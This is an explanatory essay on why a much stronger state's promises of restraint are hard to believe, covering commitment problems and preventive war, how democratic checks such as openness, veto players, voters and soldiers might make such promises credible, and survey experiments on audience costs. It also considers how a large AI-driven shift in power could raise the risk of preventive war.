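# Democratic checks and the credibility of promised restraint, and what AI could do to them

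## Why is a stronger state's promise of restraint hard to believe?

In international relations, a promise of restraint, which scholars usually call an assurance, is a state's pledge not to use its power to attack, coerce or subjugate another state. Governments give assurances in treaties, speeches and private messages. The governments that receive them find it hardest to judge how much to trust them when the promiser is much stronger, because a weaker state has few ways to punish a stronger one for breaking its promise.

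The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat also contains a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. "Stop or I'll shoot" gives a man no reason to stop if he expects to be shot either way. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that neglecting this promise helps explain why strong states coerce so badly. Three counts put the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 and 31 percent. Pauly's clearest case is Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein came to believe that the economic sanctions on his country would stay whatever he did. He told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and chose to do without the inspectors.

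Pauly distinguishes this conditional assurance ("comply and I will not punish you") from the simpler pledge "I mean you no harm", which comes with no threat and which his book leaves aside. A state that makes either pledge will be free to break it later, even if it meant the pledge when it made it. A pledge is credible when the state that receives it expects the promiser to keep it.

### The commitment problem

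A commitment problem arises when both sides know that whoever makes a promise may later have reason to break it. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gave this idea its standard form in the study of war. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. First, each government has private information about its own strength or resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Second, governments cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement, because no court or police force stands above states to enforce it, a condition the field calls anarchy.

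Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Expecting to meet again many times doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. In ordinary dealings, a cheat has to worry about retaliation in the next round and about getting a reputation for cheating. In survey experiments that Pauly cites, a record of broken bargains makes a state's later assurances harder to believe.

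For a rising state, the most important version of this problem is the preventive attack, which a rival launches now to keep it from becoming too strong later. This can happen even when the two governments understand each other perfectly, as an invented example shows. Suppose two states share territory and influence worth 100 a year. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war today, and will soon have a 60 percent chance. A war would permanently destroy a tenth of the value, leaving 90 a year.

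- If the declining state attacks today, it can expect 70 percent of 90, or 63 a year.
- If it waits, the rising state will be able to expect 60 percent of 90 from a war and will accept no less than 54. The declining state keeps 46.

A permanent split of 68 for the declining state and 32 for the rising state would be better for both than war today, from which they could expect 63 and 27. The rising state would gladly promise this split. But once it can get 54 by threatening to fight, nothing would make it settle for 32. The declining state can foresee this, so it attacks, and both end up worse off than under the split, which neither could guarantee.

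Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift must be. If the two states value the future almost as much as the present, the declining state does better to fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in its rival's chance of victory and d is the share of the value that war destroys. With a tenth destroyed, a rise of a little over 11 percentage points is enough. With half destroyed, no rise is enough, because a probability cannot go up by more than 100 points. Speed matters as well as size. If the same rise is spread over enough years, no single year's step passes the threshold, and the declining state can keep settling on slightly worse terms. Powell found this one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind several situations that scholars had treated separately, including wars in which the advantage of striking first drives the decision and quarrels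 over territory that itself confers military strength.

In Fearon's model, each state knows the other's motives and neither is bent on conquest, unlike in the more familiar security dilemma, where each side arms because it cannot be sure what the other wants. Even if the declining state does not expect an invasion, it, in Fearon's words, "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger. A pledge never to invade would therefore not be enough. The promise would have to cover all the pressure that a much stronger state can apply without going to war, and such a promise is harder to write down and check.

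Fearon finds some evidence of this problem in 1914. Some German leaders risked a general war partly because they feared Russia's growing army. Russia could in principle have promised restraint toward Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that proposing it was pointless. Fearon claims only that this preventive motive made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. His other example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to the Winter War.

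### Not knowing what the stronger state wants

Outside the model, a weaker state can seldom see a stronger state's motives, which gives it a second reason for doubt. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a declining state can learn little from a rising state's good behaviour. A rising state that plans to overturn the existing order later has good reason to cooperate now, because early hostility would provoke opposition while it is still weak. A rising state with friendly aims also cooperates, so good behaviour does not distinguish the two. Yoder thinks this is why American observers found China's intentions so hard to judge in the early 2000s.

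A rising state's growth makes its promises harder to believe but its threats easier to believe, because a state that shows it is willing to fight now will, if anything, be more willing when it is stronger. Yoder concludes that reassuring a rival is systematically harder than frightening one, though he does not think it impossible.

### Showing intentions and changing incentives

A government that wants a rival to believe its promise can try to reveal what it intends (sinking costs) or change what it will later find worth doing (tying hands). *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) treats both as costly signals, meaning acts that a government would hesitate to take if its promise were false.

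A sunk cost is one the state bears immediately and cannot recover, whatever it does later. For example, a state might spend heavily on international institutions that a rival values. A government planning to wreck them would be unlikely to do this, so the spending is evidence about its aims.

Tying hands means making a commitment believable by arranging to be penalized for breaking it. A leader who makes a public pledge to voters who will punish a breach has tied her hands to some degree, and the penalty she would face at home is called an audience cost. The method attracts honest governments because a leader who keeps her word faces no penalty.

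*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies signaling costs by when the state incurs them and whether they depend on what it does next. This adds two types to sinking costs and tying hands: costs incurred in instalments, and costs incurred now that the state can recover by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, sinking costs and tying hands made a signal more believable than a costless one only when the cost was high.

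A pure sunk cost can show a rival the promiser's present aims, but it doesn't change the promiser's later incentives. It therefore helps if the rival fears hidden hostility, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem in the numerical example, where the declining state already knows the rising state's aims and knows that they will lead to a demand for 54. Only something that lowers the value of breaking the promise, or takes away the means of breaking it, would help the declining state. Fearon mentions one possibility in his 1995 article: a rising state might hand over or limit some of its new strength to avoid an attack. European powers did something like this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries when a state that gained territory let its neighbours make compensating gains.

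Most real measures to reassure a rival partly tie a state's hands but also burden it in other ways. A state that scraps weapons, for example, loses some of its ability to attack but is also more exposed to third parties. Yoder reviews the measures scholars have proposed for reassurance, including arms reductions, arms control treaties and a preference for defensive weapons, and finds that nearly all have such drawbacks even for a state that means what it says. Honest governments may therefore avoid them, which makes dishonest governments harder to identify. Voters who punish broken promises could tie a government's hands with the least burden on an honest state, but Yoder doubts that this works as well for promises as for threats, because many voters care more about their country looking strong than about its keeping a concession to a rival.

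### The assurance dilemma

A strong state usually wants rivals to believe both its threats and its promises, but whatever a state does to make its threat more credible tends to make its assurance less so. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. The simplest case is superior strength, which makes punishment easy to believe in but also means that little would stop the stronger state from punishing a target that had already given in. Building a coalition behind a threat can have the same effect, since any member may go on punishing after the others are satisfied.

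Libya shows that a weaker state can be persuaded to trust a promise of restraint, and what it risks by doing so. In 2003 Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme after American and British officials worked to convince him that he would not be overthrown like Saddam Hussein. In Pauly's account, these assurances did more to persuade him than the fear raised by the invasion of Iraq. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to overthrow him.

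### Why AI raises the question now

Differences in economic growth usually shift the balance of power in small steps, which are somewhat less worrying under Powell's condition. Some people who build or study artificial intelligence expect it to shift the balance in one large step. They argue that the state with the most powerful AI, the leading state, could use it to gain a military advantage that others cannot match. The extreme form of such a lead is called decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could get its way against all rivals and keep that position.

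Rivals who expected this would be in the position of the declining state, with limited time in which an attack might still work. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's article this way and concludes that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops an AI that far exceeds human ability. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI executive, have also warned that a great power's approach to superintelligence could create an opportunity for a disarming preventive strike. They propose a stand-off in which the great powers threaten one another's AI projects.

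Lonergan (2025) reports their argument in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* but is wary of it. She sees a good deal of hype in the field, and notes that no one has reliable indicators of when a rival is near a tipping point, or grounds to assume that a state that develops a capability will succeed in using it militarily. She also cites the analyst Edward Geist, who expects AI to improve military deception, which would make a disarming strike harder to carry out. It is therefore disputable whether AI can confer a decisive strategic advantage, and if the shift in power were slow or modest, Powell's condition for war might never be met. A war between nuclear powers could also easily destroy more than half of what they are fighting over, and by Powell's arithmetic no shift in power would then make it worthwhile. A strike on a few data centres would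 destroy far less, provided it did not escalate.

Governments have to decide whether to launch a preventive attack before the dispute about AI is settled, though, so their decision depends on what they expect. A rival that takes the prospect seriously can attack, or it can rely on the leading state's promise. Lonergan adds that AI itself could weaken that promise. If a government hands military decisions to AI agents in ways it cannot easily reverse, it can no longer guarantee what its forces will do, and rivals that merely suspect such a handover have reason to doubt its promise.

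Outside enforcement would be of little use against a state with a lead that large, so only its internal politics could make its promise credible. Fearon's 1995 model leaves these politics out because it treats each state as a single actor. Fearon acknowledges that domestic punishment makes sense only where a leader governs on behalf of an audience that can turn against him. Real leaders need the consent or labour of other people, and some scholars argue that rivals believe democracies more readily because voters, legislatures, open government and professional soldiers can make breaking a promise difficult or politically damaging. Others doubt that these checks ever mattered much to foreign governments.

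## Why might a democracy's promise be easier to believe?

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that a ruler who bears none of the costs of a war finds it very easy to start one. In a republic, he thought, the people who would have to fight and pay have some say and will be more careful. Modern scholars took up the idea to explain why democracies seem not to fight wars against one another, and it still has official supporters. A review of thirty years of research, commissioned by the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2026), a British body that promotes democracy abroad, reports that democracies are harder to destabilise and less likely to go to war. But scholars have long disputed whether democracies are less warlike in general, and Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, noted that most at the time thought they were not.

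Much of this work is about why a rival would believe a democracy's threat to fight. A promise of restraint is credible only if the rival believes the democracy won't fight. Some of the arguments apply equally well to both, but others have to be revised for promises.

### Openness

A rival that can read a government's budget debates, listen to its opposition and follow its newspapers has a better chance of knowing whether that government is planning an attack. Andrew Kydd built on this idea in his 1997 article *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing*. He argued that states that want only security rarely fight one another because they can usually show that this is all they want, and that democracies can do this most easily because they make policy in public.

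Schultz describes two sources of information that a government does not control. One is a free press, which can tell foreigners about a state's military strength, its aims and the extent of opposition at home. The other is the opposition parties, whose statements are informative because the parties compete with the government for votes. If the public does not want a war, some opposition politician will probably say so, and the government cannot hide it. If even the opposition backs the government, foreigners have good reason to think that the government is serious.

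These arguments concern threats, but Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, apply the openness argument to reassurance. They argue that hiding hostile intentions makes it harder for a government to exploit a rival. The government has to coordinate ministries, commanders and diplomats, and any of their communications may leak and provoke a response from abroad. It can lower this risk by monitoring its staff and restricting information, but then the people who must carry out the plan know too little to do it well. So where secrets are hard to keep, a government's lack of visible hostility is evidence of good intentions.

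Suppose, for example, that a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a government is secretly hostile. If a hostile plan would have a 60 percent chance of coming to light within a year, a year in which none does should lower the rival's estimate to about 29 percent. If the chance of discovery were only 10 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 47 percent.

Yoder and Spaniel's argument is about how hard it is to keep secrets under any form of government, and their case study is imperial Germany in the July 1914 crisis. Democracies have the advantage only if they leak more than other states do. Colaresi (2014), in *Not So Exceptional*, points out that democracies deliberately let their executives keep national-security secrets, and that even Kant and Jeremy Bentham, who both advocated openness in government, allowed for this. Those secrets include plans to attack another country,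 so a democracy may be least open about what a rival most needs to know.

Outsiders may also misread what they see. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord define transparency as a condition in which outsiders can learn a government's preferences, intentions and capabilities (quoted in Comor's 2002 review of *Power and Conflict in the Age of Transparency*). Their 1999 study covers seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969, in which neither side wanted war. Four of them led to war anyway. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, the study found that transparency often made the crisis worse, and that its effect was unclear only in the case of the First World War.

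Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israeli politics closely in 1967. The press gave most space to the most belligerent Israeli leaders and also reported that the public was divided, so Nasser could find support for whatever he already believed. He concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain, and war broke out in June. In 1898, when Britain and France quarrelled over the Upper Nile, newspapers in both countries emphasized hostile statements over conciliatory ones. Officials avoided war partly by negotiating in secret, and France had to accept a humiliating diplomatic defeat.

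The same thing could happen to a promise of restraint. In an open leading state, some politicians and generals will always talk about using its advantage, and a nervous rival can take their words as the government's real intentions. Openness also shows the rival how far ahead the leading state is and how quickly the gap is growing, which would help it decide whether to attack before it is too late. Aftergood (2006), in *The Limits of Transparency*, reports Lord's warning that information about military strength can reveal weakness and so encourage strong states to attack weak ones, though Lord thinks openness is good for international politics on the whole.

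Even perfect openness would not solve the commitment problem, because it cannot show what the next government will want, or what the present one will want when it is stronger. It can still let a rival see that a policy has changed, but this helps only if the rival is strong enough to act on it.

### Separated powers

A veto player is a person or body whose consent a government needs before it can change policy. The more veto players a state has, the argument goes, the longer its policies, including its promises, will last.

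Suppose a state's policy toward a rival is measured on a scale from 0 (complete restraint) to 10 (domination), and the state has promised to stay at 3. The president wants 8 and the legislature wants 2. Any increase would move policy further from the legislature's preference, so it refuses, and policy stays at 3. Then an election moves the legislature's preference to 6. It now prefers anything between 3 and 9 to the promised policy, so the president can get 8.

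The promise lasted because the two bodies disagreed, and a veto player that shared the president's wishes would have added nothing. *Are Some Democracies More Dangerous Than Others?*, a dissertation on twenty-nine democracies since the Second World War, similarly finds that democracies start more conflicts when the legislative opposition is weak and the cabinet is a large coalition. A large coalition contains many parties with a nominal veto, so counting veto players would make these governments look more restrained than they are.

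Peter Cowhey applied the argument to great powers' promises to support international arrangements such as NATO and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty. In *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, his 1993 article on Japan and the United States, he argues that few countries will give such arrangements more than token support unless the great powers can commit to them credibly. A leading state would need constraints at home, which may hold its leaders to an agreement even when nothing abroad compels them to keep it. Cowhey adds that domestic politics affects how easily other countries can monitor whether a great power is keeping its word.

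Lisa Martin's book *Democratic Commitments* (2000) gives legislatures the central role in making a democracy's promises credible. Executives sign agreements, but legislatures usually have to pass the laws and vote the money to carry them out, so Martin looks for their influence at this later stage. She treats the two branches as trading with each other rather than competing for control. A legislature with a regular part in making an agreement has less reason to obstruct it, so foreign governments can expect it to be carried out. According to Alm and Burkhart's review of the book, her cases include American food aid to countries such as Egypt and India, where attempts to use the aid for long-term commitments failed without support from Congress. Denmark's parliament takes part early in European Union negotiations, and the country has a better record of implementing what it agrees to. The reviewers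 praise the historical work but note that Martin collected little original data.

Martin later asked why an American president would ever submit an agreement to the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, when an executive agreement avoids that vote. *The President and International Commitments* (Martin 2003) argues that getting a treaty through the Senate takes time and effort, so a president who chooses this route gives foreigners reason to think that she intends to comply. That effort is mostly a sunk cost, so it shows what this president wants but does little to bind a later one.

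Martin's evidence does not easily apply to a promise of restraint. A legislature must act to carry out a food-aid commitment, but it has nothing to implement when the promise is not to attack. Instead, it can refuse consent or money when a leader wants to attack. This is closer to T. Clifton Morgan and Sally Campbell's argument that dividing authority makes it easier for opponents of a war to veto it. That power matters only if the leader has to ask first and the attack lasts long enough for a refusal to make a difference.

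Separation of powers helps make a promise not to attack credible, but it can weaken a promise to stop punishing a state once it complies. To lift sanctions, for example, a government has to change its policy, and any veto player can block the change.

### Voters

Voters might restrain a leader because they dislike the harm and expense of war or because they dislike a leader who breaks her word. Kant had the first reason in mind. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman added that democratic institutions make it easier for challengers to remove a government after a war that fails or brings heavy losses, so a democratic leader risks more by fighting than a dictator does.

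Fearon introduced the idea of audience costs in 1994 to explain why foreign governments believe some threats. A leader who publicly threatens war and then backs down looks weak, and her opponents at home will say so. The larger this political penalty, the less likely she is to bluff, so a foreign government should take her threats more seriously. Elections make it easy for the public to impose the penalty, so Fearon expected democracies to make more believable threats.

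Schultz saw that the two ideas lead to opposite predictions when a challenger makes a demand and threatens to use force. The target can give in or resist, and if it resists, the challenger can back down or fight. If democratic leaders mainly have more to lose from war, a view Schultz calls "institutional constraints", a target should doubt that a democracy will fight and should resist more often. If they mainly find it harder to bluff, which he calls the "informational perspective", a target should expect a democracy to carry out its threats and should resist less often.

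Schultz tested this on militarized disputes between 1816 and 1980. Targets were less likely to respond with military action when the state that started the dispute was a democracy, and the difference was as large as that between being challenged by a minor power and by a major one. This supports the informational view. Schultz also ran a partial test of another explanation, that democracies picked on states that were unlikely to resist, and tentatively ruled it out.

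Schultz's result is evidence against one of the main reasons for believing democracies' promises of restraint, but his data limit how much it shows. A leader who expects war to do too much political damage at home should make threats that are hard to believe and promises that are easy to believe, and Schultz found that targets do not see democratic leaders this way. However, every dispute in his data begins with a state that has already threatened another. Leaders whom voters had restrained would mostly have made no threat, so they would not appear in the data. The test therefore gives good evidence of how foreigners read a democracy that has decided to be aggressive, and much less evidence of how often voters prevent that decision.

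The informational view does not straightforwardly imply that a democracy's promises are easier to believe either. If democracies reveal their true preferences, foreigners will find out both when a government is peaceful and when it is not. This would help honest governments, which, as Yoder argues, have trouble distinguishing themselves from dishonest ones, but it would not make any government more peaceful.

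The audience-cost argument can also be applied to promises of restraint. A leader who publicly promises not to use force and then uses it, which scholars call backing in, has broken her word, just like one who backs down from a threat. Whether voters will punish her depends on why they punish leaders at all, and theorists disagree about this. Schultz remarks in a footnote that poker players know bluffing can be sensible, so it's not obvious why voters should object to a leader caught bluffing. Fearon assumed that voters value the national honour and resent leaders who damage it. In *International Crises and Domestic Politics* (Smith 1998), voters instead judge a leader's competence by how a crisis turns out, and false promises expose a leader as incompetent. Schultz doubts that this is the full explanation, because it is unclear why a leader who threatens and then does nothing should look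 worse than one who never threatened.

The argument carries over to promises fairly well if voters care about honour and think the nation's honour is at stake in a promise to a foreign rival, but badly if they care about competence. A leader who breaks a promise and wins quickly may look very competent. Voters would then punish leaders whose aggression failed, and a much weaker rival can hardly count on making it fail. Only evidence about voters can settle which motive matters more, and survey researchers have looked for it.

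Breaking a promise could also damage a state's reputation abroad, and Takei describes this risk as another way of tying hands. He notes that researchers still have limited evidence on when such damage occurs. Dictatorships can face the same risk, so it gives democracies no special advantage. A state that no longer needed other countries' cooperation would also have less to fear from it.

### Soldiers and officials

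A leader who breaks a promise not to attack needs planners, lawyers, commanders, pilots and intelligence officers to carry out the attack, and in a democracy many of these people owe their loyalty to the law. American officers, for example, swear to support and defend the Constitution, but not to obey the president. Someone who thinks an order is unlawful might refuse it, delay it, resign, or tell the legislature or the press.

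An order is more likely to fail when more people are able to stop it. If fourteen people each had an independent 5 percent chance of stopping an order, it would fail about half the time. In practice, the chances are not independent, because people look to their colleagues before they refuse, and a leader can replace someone who objects. Still, the check can work without anyone refusing, because a leader who expects refusals may never give the order.

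Yoder and Spaniel's argument also applies here. The more people a leader must tell about a plan, the more likely it is to leak, but telling fewer people will probably make the plan worse. Soldiers and officials can therefore protect a promise by exposing a plan to break it, as well as by refusing to take part.

Soldiers' refusal to follow orders is a limited check because breaking a promise to another country is often legal at home. A pledge made in a speech does not bind a general, though a ratified treaty may give her firmer ground for refusing. The form of a promise could therefore matter to a rival for this reason as well as the one Martin gives, which is the effort of getting a treaty through the Senate. Professional soldiers also learn to obey elected civilians, and a general who overrode a lawful decision to go to war would damage democracy in another way. Soldiers in dictatorships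 can refuse orders too, and dictators worry about their armies, though they have more freedom to promote officers for personal loyalty.

### The settlement of 1945

The main historical claim for this theory concerns the United States after the Second World War. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks what a state does when victory suddenly makes it much stronger than all others. It can dominate them, abandon them, or try to turn its advantage into an order they will accept. To build that order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. It does this through what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint, in which the leading state joins institutions that limit how it can use its power, and in return the weaker states commit to an arrangement that suits it.

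In a constitutional democracy, the loser of an election accepts defeat because the winner can't use one victory to take everything. Ikenberry thinks international institutions can do something similar by limiting what he calls the "returns to power". As the gap in strength grows, weaker states want such limits more, and the leading state is able to offer more of them. He also thinks democracies are better at making these limits last, because agreements between democracies are harder to undo.

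Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. Ikenberry argues that these institutions, together with the openness of American politics, made American power less frightening. West Germany regained its sovereignty and rearmed, but inside NATO and under legal limits. American troops stayed to protect it and reassure its neighbours.

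Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, sets out the reply of realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power. Kenneth Waltz holds that the Soviet threat kept the Western allies together, and that without it weaker states should join forces against the United States. Robert Gilpin stresses the American military guarantee and the dollar. He argues that allies opened their markets because they needed protection, and that American purchases made the bargain worth keeping. American interests explain a good deal too. Before the Second World War, Germany, Japan and Britain had each built closed trading blocs, and American planners concluded that the United States needed access to markets and raw materials in Europe and Asia. George Kennan, then the State Department's chief planner, wrote in 1948 that the United States had about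 half the world's wealth and 6.3 percent of its people, and that its task was to preserve this disparity safely.

Ikenberry accepts much of this. He lists American power and the oceans separating the United States from other great powers as two of the four supports of the postwar order, alongside democratic institutions and the appeal of American society. He disagrees with the realists about whether democracy and institutions had an independent effect.

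Ikenberry's best evidence comes from the years after the Soviet threat disappeared. American output grew by 26 percent between 1990 and 1998, against 17 percent in Europe and 7 percent in Japan, yet the allies stayed and no coalition formed against the United States. Waltz replied that balancing would come eventually, but he gave no date, which makes his prediction hard to test. Ikenberry mentions in a footnote a different explanation from William Wohlforth, another realist, who argued that the United States was so strong that nobody could hope to balance against it. If so, weaker states would have behaved the same way whether they trusted American restraint or had given up on balancing.

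The case is weaker still as evidence about promises of restraint because the allies did not need much persuading that the Americans would not dominate them. By Ikenberry's account, many of them worried more about abandonment than domination. When the American secretary of state George Marshall announced aid for Europe in 1947, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, was first of all relieved that the Americans would not withdraw as they had after the First World War. The historian Geir Lundestad called the result an "empire by invitation".

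The United States also treated some states very differently from others. Roland notes in his review of *After Victory* that, in Ikenberry's account, the United States built one order of rules and consultation for its Western allies and Japan, and another for the communist countries that rested on traditional economic, political and military power. Ikenberry concedes that US interventions in Latin America during the Cold War give critics plenty to cite. American voters, courts and Congress were the same in every case, so they cannot by themselves explain why the United States showed so much more restraint toward Western Europe.

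The most relevant episode for a rival is the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union accepted a united Germany inside NATO. Ikenberry argues that Soviet leaders gave way sooner, and on terms better for the West, because they could see that Western institutions made Western governments less likely to take advantage of them. Here a rival relied on democratic restraint while its power was falling, which is the kind of evidence the theory needs. But the Soviet Union was also in economic trouble and had few good alternatives, and it kept thousands of nuclear weapons in case its trust was misplaced. A state facing a rival with a decisive strategic advantage would have no such protection.

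### An illustrative model

A small model can show how the four checks work together. The numbers are invented and only their relations matter. A leader breaks a promise of restraint if

(1 − q)G − pA − C > 0

where G is what she would gain from a successful attack, q is the chance that someone blocks her order, p is the chance that the public learns of it, A is the political price she pays if it does, and C is the cost of fighting.

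Suppose G is 10, q is 0.5, p is 0.8, A is 5 and C is 2. The leader's expected gain from breaking the promise is 5, because the order has an even chance of being blocked. Her expected political penalty is 4, and her losses from fighting are 2. Breaking the promise would leave her with a total of −1, so she keeps it.

| Term | Value | Main source of the check | The promise fails if, with the rest unchanged, |
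| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G, gain from attacking | 10 | none | G rises above 12 |
| q, chance that someone blocks the order | 0.5 | legislature, courts, soldiers, officials | q falls below 0.4 |
| p, chance that the public learns of it | 0.8 | press, opposition, leaks | p falls below 0.6 |
| A, political price | 5 | voters | A falls below 3.75 |
| C, cost of fighting | 2 | voters who bear the cost, the rival's defences | C falls below 1 |

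The margin is small. The formula subtracts the leader's loss from fighting even when someone blocks the order. If it subtracts that loss only when the attack goes ahead, the total is exactly 0 and she has no reason to prefer either course.

Openness has no effect in this model if voters don't care, because p only matters when multiplied by A. Even if voters do care, a large enough gain can always outweigh a fixed political penalty. If G doubles to 20, the total is 4 and the leader attacks, although voters are as angry as before. A 90 percent chance of a block would still stop her, because it reduces the expected gain itself.

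The rival has to guess these numbers. Suppose it would lose 100 if the leader betrayed it and 30 if it attacked first. It will attack if it puts the chance of betrayal above 30 percent. Now suppose it knows every number except A, and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that A is 3. If A were 3, the leader's total would be 0.6 and she would break the promise. The rival's expected loss from waiting is therefore about 33, so it attacks, even though A is 5 and the leader would have kept her word.

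The promise becomes harder to believe over time, because it has to survive every new leader and every change in public mood. If the rival thinks the chance of betrayal is 5 percent in any one year, the total chance passes 30 percent in the seventh year. But a rival that expects to suffer badly from its own attack can tolerate much more doubt. If it would lose 60 in the war instead of 30, the threshold doubles from 30 to 60 percent.

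## Do voters punish a leader who breaks a promise not to use force?

A leader who breaks a promise not to fight has usually also started a war, and voters react to both. Real cases therefore show little about how much voters punish the broken promise itself, so political scientists mostly rely on survey experiments. They invent a crisis, give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of it, and ask everyone whether they approve of how the president behaved. Because the versions are assigned at random, a clear difference in approval must come from the difference between them.

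Tomz (2007), *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, reports an experiment on threats that became a model for later studies. Respondents read about a foreign country invading its neighbour. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and that it did. Others read that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Approval of the president was about 16 points lower after the empty threat, and the penalty was larger if the president had escalated further before giving up. Politically active citizens were especially likely to disapprove. Seventy-two percent of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. People who disapprove for that reason should also object to a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it.

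### The experiments on backing in

*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) kept Tomz's story and added this missing case. Between June and August 2014, the researchers recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The president in the story either "said the United States would stay out of the conflict" or announced that American forces would help push out the invader if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president either sent troops or didn't. Some respondents whose president changed course also read that new information had prompted the change and that military experts agreed with it. There were six groups of about 370 people each.

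| What the president said | What the president did | Respondents who approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

Levy and colleagues compare presidents who took the same action, which isolates the effect of having first said they would do the opposite. A president who stayed out after threatening to fight lost 22 points, and one who sent troops after promising to stay out lost 12 (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 19). The penalty for breaking a promise to stay out is therefore probably real but could be quite small.

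A leader who has already made the promise would instead compare her approval if she keeps it with her approval if she breaks it. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, make a similar point about threats: the political damage from backing down means little until one compares it with the political damage from going to war. Breaking the promise to stay out lowered the president's approval by 10 points compared with keeping it (41 against 51), while breaking the threat lowered it by 24 (29 against 53).

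Quek also ran an experiment on backing in, published in 2017 as *Type II Audience Costs*, and found that leaders paid for it. He divides the price into two parts. One is the cost of being inconsistent. The other is the loss of what he calls a nonbelligerence dividend, the credit a leader gets for keeping the country out of a fight. Levy and colleagues' figures allow a similar division:

cost of breaking the promise = (53 − 41) + (51 − 53) = 12 − 2 = 10

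The first bracket is the penalty for inconsistency. The second is the credit for staying out, which is slightly negative here because respondents liked a war to rescue an invaded neighbour about as much as staying out of it. If voters hated the war, the second bracket would be large and a promise to avoid the war would be much safer. If they wanted the war, the second bracket could be negative enough to cancel the penalty for inconsistency.

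When a president backed in, the share of respondents who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American promises rose by more than 30 points, about as much as after an empty threat. But the share who thought the president incompetent rose by only 8 points, compared with more than 30 after an empty threat, and there was little sign that people thought the country's reputation had suffered. Many respondents evidently thought the president had made American promises less believable but didn't mind enough to withdraw their approval.

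Levy and colleagues offer two explanations for why respondents punished backing in less than backing out. Respondents may have assumed that a president who backed in was acting on new information. Among those who read nothing about new information, people whose president had backed in were 8 points more likely to assume there was some. Or respondents may have heard "the United States will stay out" as "the United States will stay out for now", in which case sending troops later hardly breaks a promise.

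Even this modest penalty did not appear when Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 (*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, 2022). As in many other studies, respondents punished a president who backed out of a threat. But they were no less supportive of a president who backed into a war than of one who had been consistent. Takei and Paolino suggest that researchers may have overstated how much voters care about consistency, or that voters care about it only at some times and in some settings. American forces were leaving Afghanistan that summer, which might have changed how people felt about sending troops abroad, though it's hard to say in which direction.

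Many more studies have measured the penalty for empty threats than the penalty for broken promises of peace. A rival using these surveys to predict how American voters would behave could reasonably expect anything from no penalty to a loss of about ten points. Mechanical Turk's users were also younger and better educated than Americans in general (86 percent of the 2014 sample were under 44, against 44 percent of adults). However, Levy and colleagues got similar results among men and women, and among more and less educated people.

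### Pretexts

The most worrying result for a weaker state is that approval for the president who backed in rose from 41 to 51 percent when the story included new information. That was within 2 points of approval for the president who had threatened war and carried it out, a gap too small to distinguish from zero, and the same as approval for the president who had promised to stay out and did.

In this experiment, "new information" combined the claims that fresh intelligence showed intervention to be in the American interest and that military experts agreed. Levy and colleagues tested the claims separately in a follow-up survey. Each reduced the penalty for inconsistency by itself, and the intelligence claim reduced it slightly more.

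A government that wanted to break a promise of restraint could easily find a justification like this. It controls most of what its public knows about a rival's military plans, and a rival is usually doing something that looks threatening. In the previous section's illustrative model, the leader kept her promise only if the political penalty for breaking it was above 3.75. If a pretext reduced that penalty in the same proportion as in the survey, from 12 to 2, it would fall from 5 to about 0.8, and she would attack.

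The survey probably overstates how well pretexts work, though. Respondents read the new information as part of the story, and nobody in the story disputed it. A real president would make the claim herself, and an opposition politician or a journalist might say it was false.

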